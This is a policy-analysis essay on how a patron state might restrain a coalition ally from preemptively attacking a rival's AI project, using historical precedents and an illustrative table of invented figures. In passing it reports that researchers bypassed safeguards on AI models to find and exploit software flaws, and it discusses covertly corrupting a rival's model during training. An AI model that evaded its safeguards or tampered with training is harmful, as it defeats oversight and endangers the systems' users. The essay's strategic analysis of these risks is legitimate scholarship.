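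Related work mostly doesn't cover disputes between allies. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, describe the conditions that would make states more or less likely to go to war over AI. *The Closing Window* (2026) assumes that the United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement to limit AI, though it predicts that this will become harder if fewer states align with either power. *The Coalition* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, compares such an agreement to wartime alliances like the one against Hitler. It explains why rivals might join, but not how they would stop one member from attacking too soon.

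The evidence on which levers would work therefore has to come from disputes over islands, canals and reactors, so the conclusions are tentative. The hypothetical case here is a coalition that has threatened to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, as in the MAIM proposal. Its patron supplies most of the protection, chips and advanced models. A weaker member wants to attack now, and the others do not.

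### Leaving the ally to face the consequences

The patron could warn the ally that it would have to fight without the patron's help. Netanyahu called off a large strike on Iran in June 2026 after Trump gave him such a warning, but Israel attacked in 1967 despite a similar one from Lyndon Johnson. The warning works only if the patron learns of the plan in time and the ally expects to need help. The ally must also believe the patron would stay out. That is doubtful if the target is a great power's AI project, because the great power might retaliate against both of them.

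Refusing to defend the ally against retaliation is a narrower threat and a little easier to believe. In November 2026 Netanyahu reportedly wanted American help against Iranian missiles before he attacked, and backed off when Washington discouraged him. The threat would worry any ally within range of the rival's missiles and short of interceptors. It would worry the ally less if the rival was likely to retaliate with cyberattacks, because software companies send security fixes to customers everywhere and a government could not easily leave one country out. If the patron's companies run data centers on the ally's territory, refusing to defend the ally would leave those exposed too.

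Retaliation could also hit coalition members that took no part in the attack. Tech Policy Press describes the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf as the first publicly confirmed military attacks on commercial AI infrastructure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Iran's military also publicly threatened a data center that OpenAI is developing in the United Arab Emirates. Members that host data centers would have good reason to help restrain the hawkish ally, much as American allies in the Middle East lobbied Washington against an Israeli strike in November.

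### Withholding equipment and intelligence

Chiang Kai-shek needed American transport planes in 1963, and Israel needed American identification codes in 1991. Withholding such help works even if the ally doubts the patron's threats, so it is probably the strongest lever when the ally lacks something essential. An ally planning an air raid on a distant data center might lack refueling aircraft. Hackers and saboteurs would mostly need intelligence about the target.

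The patron could also withhold intelligence about the rival, but an ally without good information may fear the worst. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They expect governments to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. Uncertainty seems to have made Park Chung-hee more reckless in 1968, so a sensible patron would share its estimate of the rival's progress but withhold the locations and network details that an attacker would need.

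### Consent clauses and shared command

Washington secured its veto over Taiwanese attacks and its continued command of South Korea's army while negotiating defense treaties that both allies wanted. A coalition would likewise have to get its consent clause early, while members still cared more about joining than about keeping their freedom to attack.

The clause would have to cover cyberattacks, hired saboteurs and the killing of researchers as well as air strikes. Members might sign it, but few intelligence services would put their covert operations under a foreign commander. South Korea, for example, kept its secret raids on the North outside the American-led command.

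A hawkish member would also want something in return, most likely a promise that the coalition would attack once the rival crossed some threshold. Cyrus Vance refused Park a similar guarantee in 1968 because he could not define a threshold for raids, and one for AI would be even harder to define. The coalition could instead let any member call an emergency meeting within two days, where the others would have to bring their evidence. That would not commit anyone to attack, and a member that could force such a meeting would have less reason to act in secret.

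### Aid and guarantees

Lyndon Johnson's military aid helped calm Park in 1968 but also paid for attack aircraft. Mueller's rule of thumb is that rewards work best when the benefits continue and depend on good behavior. A single payment for canceling a strike provides no continuing benefit that the patron could withdraw if the ally misbehaved later, and it might encourage the ally to threaten another strike.

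Aid that makes the ally less vulnerable to a rival with better AI would be more useful. It could pay for stronger cyber defenses, backup power and communications, and copies of government data stored abroad. None of these would help the ally bomb a rival. Frelinger and Mueller recommend a similar emphasis on resilience for the American AI industry, partly to avoid conflict over AI.

The patron could also promise to protect the ally if a rival with superior AI tried to coerce it. The ally would put little value on this promise if it expected the rival to overpower the patron too. The patron's nuclear weapons would reassure the ally only if it trusted the patron to risk nuclear war on its behalf.

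### Chips, computing power and models

Financial pressure worked on Britain in 1956 because the government needed dollars by a fixed date. Many American allies now depend on the United States for AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5 percent. They found no publicly known major concentration of AI chips operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Even projects meant to reduce this dependence need American products. Japan's Noetra, which is building AI models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

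In June 2026 the American government showed how quickly it could cut off access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

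The government was worried about hacking, not an ally's war plans, and applied the order to all foreign countries alike. The order shows that a cutoff can be fast, but not that Washington could direct one at a single ally. Its legal basis was also doubtful. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. In a crisis, a court could suspend a cutoff just when the patron needed it.

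Refusing to sell new chips would work more slowly than cutting off models, because the ally would keep the chips it already had. An ally can also prepare for either measure. Brookings advises middle powers to stockpile processors, make their software easy to move between cloud providers, and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a fallback. Each of these steps would weaken a later threat to cut the ally off.

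An ally planning a cyberattack might need the patron's AI models to carry it out. Mayer Brown says the June order reportedly followed warnings that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's models, which could then find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If the ally used such a model over the internet, the company running it might notice, and the patron could cut off the ally's access. The ally could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though the attack might then be less effective.

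A more basic drawback of a cutoff is that it could strengthen the ally's motive for attacking, which is fear that the rival will have better AI. Losing the patron's models would leave the ally further behind, and even the threat of losing them might convince it that it could rely on nobody. Promising continued access is safer, because an ally that can count on the patron's best models has less to fear from the rival's and knows that it could lose that access by attacking.

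### Substitutes for a strike

A substitute for an attack has to delay the rival or make its project less frightening, and the ally has to see this happening before it thinks its chance to attack has passed. France's secret safeguards at Osirak could not reassure Begin because he did not know about them. Bush's plan for an ultimatum to Syria did not satisfy Olmert, who expected Assad to stall until the reactor was running.

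Inspecting the rival's project would be the hardest to arrange. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military uses are nearly impossible to tell apart, and inspections thorough enough to distinguish them would reveal commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose standards would make military AI recognizably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring separate hardware. This would do little to reassure an ally that mainly feared a general-purpose model that a private company was training for ordinary customers.

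Monitoring from outside requires less of the rival. Coalition members could pool satellite images, estimates of electricity use and records of chip purchases, and let the hawkish member's own analysts study them. The results would be rough, but the members would at least be arguing over the same evidence. Monitoring would matter even more under an agreement with the rival because, as Delaney warns, states unsure whether others are complying will feel pressure to cheat first.

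The patron could also offer joint pressure on the rival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would bring other AI developers into an agreement or suppress their work. If the project is in a smaller country, pressure from both superpowers might satisfy a hawkish ally better than its own strike would. If the project is Chinese, this option depends on China's consent. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set up a channel for talks on AI, according to CNAS. But an ally that thinks it has only months left would not wait for a treaty.

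Another substitute would be covert sabotage under joint control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program as one example of states sabotaging a rival's military technology. In 1968, Bonesteel similarly proposed that the United States and South Korea run raids on the North together. The patron would gain a say over targets and timing, but would share responsibility for an attack it might have preferred to avoid.

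### Telling the rival, or planning with the ally

In June 1962 American diplomats assured China that Washington would not support an invasion by Chiang. A similar message to an AI rival could give it less reason to strike first and might spare the patron some of the retaliation. But a rival that had just lost a data center to the patron's close ally might not believe the message unless the patron had publicly opposed the attack beforehand.

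Revealing a specific plan would be much harsher. The rival could protect the target and might arrest or kill the ally's agents. The patron could threaten to reveal the plan, as Bush could have threatened to announce the discovery of the Syrian reactor in 2007. But if it carried out the threat, the other members would probably stop telling it about their own plans.

Joint planning is a gentler way to delay an attack. Kennedy's officials kept Chiang occupied in 1962 with studies and preparations for small airdrops. This works only if the ally believes the planning may lead to action and that it has time to wait. An ally that expects the rival to win within months would see a six-month study as stalling. Planning that began earlier would have a better chance. It would also keep the patron in touch with the ally's officers, who might warn the patron of a secret attack, as South Korean generals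 warned Bonesteel. But the patron would be helping to prepare an attack it hoped to prevent.

### One scenario in two versions

Suppose a rival begins training a model that the hawkish member expects to give the rival a decisive advantage within four months. The patron thinks the rival needs at least a year and may never succeed. In the first version of this scenario, the member plans to bomb the rival's largest data center. It needs the patron's refueling aircraft to reach the target and the patron's missile defenses to withstand retaliation. In the second version, the member has an agent inside the project who can corrupt the model during training, and it expects to be able to deny involvement.

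The earlier model of a hawkish ally's choice gives a rough idea of how much the patron could do in each version. The table's probabilities and losses are invented. The last two columns show how large a loss the patron would have to impose on a defiant member to make it hold back.

| Plan | Chance that the attack succeeds | Share of the stake the member expects to keep by waiting | Losses from the attack | Penalty needed if the stake is worth 100 | Penalty needed if the stake is worth 400 |
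|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike with the patron's help | 70% | 40% | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| Air strike without the patron's help | 30% | 40% | 30 | None | None |
| Covert sabotage | 50% | 40% | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Covert sabotage when the patron has offered a substitute | 50% | 50% | 5 | None | None |

In the first version, a patron that helped with the attack but threatened to end the alliance afterward would soon run out of leverage, because the penalty it needed would rise from 20 to 110 as the stake grew, while the alliance would be worth no more than before. If the member saw an even chance that the rival would soon overpower the patron too, it would value the patron's future protection only about half as much as usual. Refusing the aircraft and missile defenses works at either stake, because it leaves the member better off waiting.

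In the second version, the patron has no aircraft to refuse, and missile defense matters only if the rival identifies the attacker. The penalties in the table look small, but the patron could impose them only if it found out. If the member put the chance of discovery at 25 percent, the penalty would have to be four times as large, or 20 for the smaller stake and 140 for the larger. A consent clause and a threat to cut off AI access also depend on discovery.

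A good substitute still works in the second version. In the table, it raises the share that the member expects to keep from 40 to 50 percent, which leaves the member no reason to attack at either stake. A more modest substitute might be enough for the smaller stake but not the larger one. Joint planning and shared monitoring could also help, mainly because people who work together every week might accidentally reveal something about the plan. A patron that learned of the plan this way could threaten to tell the rival to check its model for tampering.

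The member may also be overestimating how well it can hide its sabotage. Mueller notes that attacks subtle enough to conceal may achieve less. If the tampering delayed the rival by only a few weeks, the member would have to repeat it or destroy equipment, and each further attack would make exposure more likely. The rival might also blame the patron without waiting for proof, which gives the patron its own reason to get better at tracing sabotage by its allies and to let them know it can. Doubling the chance of discovery to 50 percent would halve the penalty needed to deter the member.

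### A patron with its own AI project

The patron's estimate that the rival needs at least another year will help restrain the member only if the member believes it. A patron that runs a leading AI project has reasons to play down the danger. It may not want attacks on data centers to become normal, because its own would be obvious targets, and it may want its allies to keep depending on its models. American and Israeli experts at least agreed about Iraq's progress in 1980, but AI experts might not agree on the facts.

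The member might also fear the patron's project. Forethought proposes that middle powers keep supplying the United States with advanced chips in return for access to its best models. Later they would demand kill switches that let them destroy American data centers if Washington broke the deal. An American government seems very unlikely to agree to this. A more modest step would be to let allied scientists work inside the patron's project, where they could judge for themselves how much a rival still had to do.

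A leading project also helps the patron in some ways, because its engineers know the remaining technical problems well and its models give an ally some protection against being left behind. But a patron racing the rival might secretly welcome sabotage it did not order and could deny. It would then have little reason to use its power against the ally, just as Bush had little reason to stop Olmert in 2007.

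### When the patron wants to strike

In the CNAS report that urges Washington to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project, the United States is the would-be attacker. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with allies on AGI, which would at least give those allies a way to object. Britain's refusal to take part helped keep the United States out of Indochina in 1954, but objections from several allies did not prevent the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

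American allies supply things that the AI industry needs. Brookings lists lithography systems for making chips, semiconductor materials and high-bandwidth memory, which come from Europe, Japan and South Korea. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) adds that Japan and other allies can restrict access to their own AI markets. These levers work slowly, while a strike could be over in minutes. Withholding lithography machines, for example, would mostly affect chips not yet made. Brookings also advises against using these supplies to apply pressure, because that would invite a confrontation with Washington.

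Refusing bases or airspace would affect an air strike sooner. The United States could probably work around one refusal, as it did when Turkey denied passage to an American division in 2003, and it could carry out cyber sabotage without allied bases or airspace. Allies would have more influence if they acted together, but Washington may discourage that. Reuters reported in August 2026 that a draft State Department letter would tell governments that members of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Brookings thinks the wording is broad enough to cover groups that have nothing to do with China.

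Britain's objection carried weight in 1954 largely because Congress insisted on allied participation. An ally worried about an American strike on Chinese AI might therefore do better to lobby Congress early for the same requirement than to threaten Washington later.

### Does restraint weaken deterrence?

MAIM depends on the rival believing that someone will sabotage its project. If the coalition visibly holds back its most aggressive member, the rival may decide that nobody will. *The Closing Window* raises a similar concern that leaders who agree to limit AI may be unwilling to commit to using force. But it argues that leaders worried enough to limit their own AI would probably also be worried enough to enforce the limits on others. That argument is less reassuring for a coalition whose members are still building advanced AI.

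But a threat also fails if obeying it does not make the rival safer. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance of attack if it continues its project and a 35 percent chance if it stops, because one coalition member may strike anyway. Stopping reduces its risk by 15 points. If the coalition gained control of that member, the chances might fall to 35 percent if the rival continues and 5 percent if it stops. An attack would be less likely in either case, but stopping would now reduce the rival's risk by 30 points.

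To get this benefit, the coalition has to rule out attacks by a single member without ruling out a joint one. Washington did something similar in 1962, when it disowned an invasion of mainland China but left open whether it would defend the offshore islands. The coalition would not have to say exactly what would trigger a joint attack. Delaney observes that nobody has defined what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than if it knew nobody would respond.

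The coalition would still lose some deterrence. A rival may doubt that a group can agree to attack, especially if the rival can win over one reluctant member. Keeping the restraint private would help, but the hawkish ally might leak the dispute to embarrass the patron. The objection also assumes that the coalition should threaten an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A coalition that did this could restrain its hawkish member without weakening any threat of its own, though it could no longer ask that member to wait for a joint strike.
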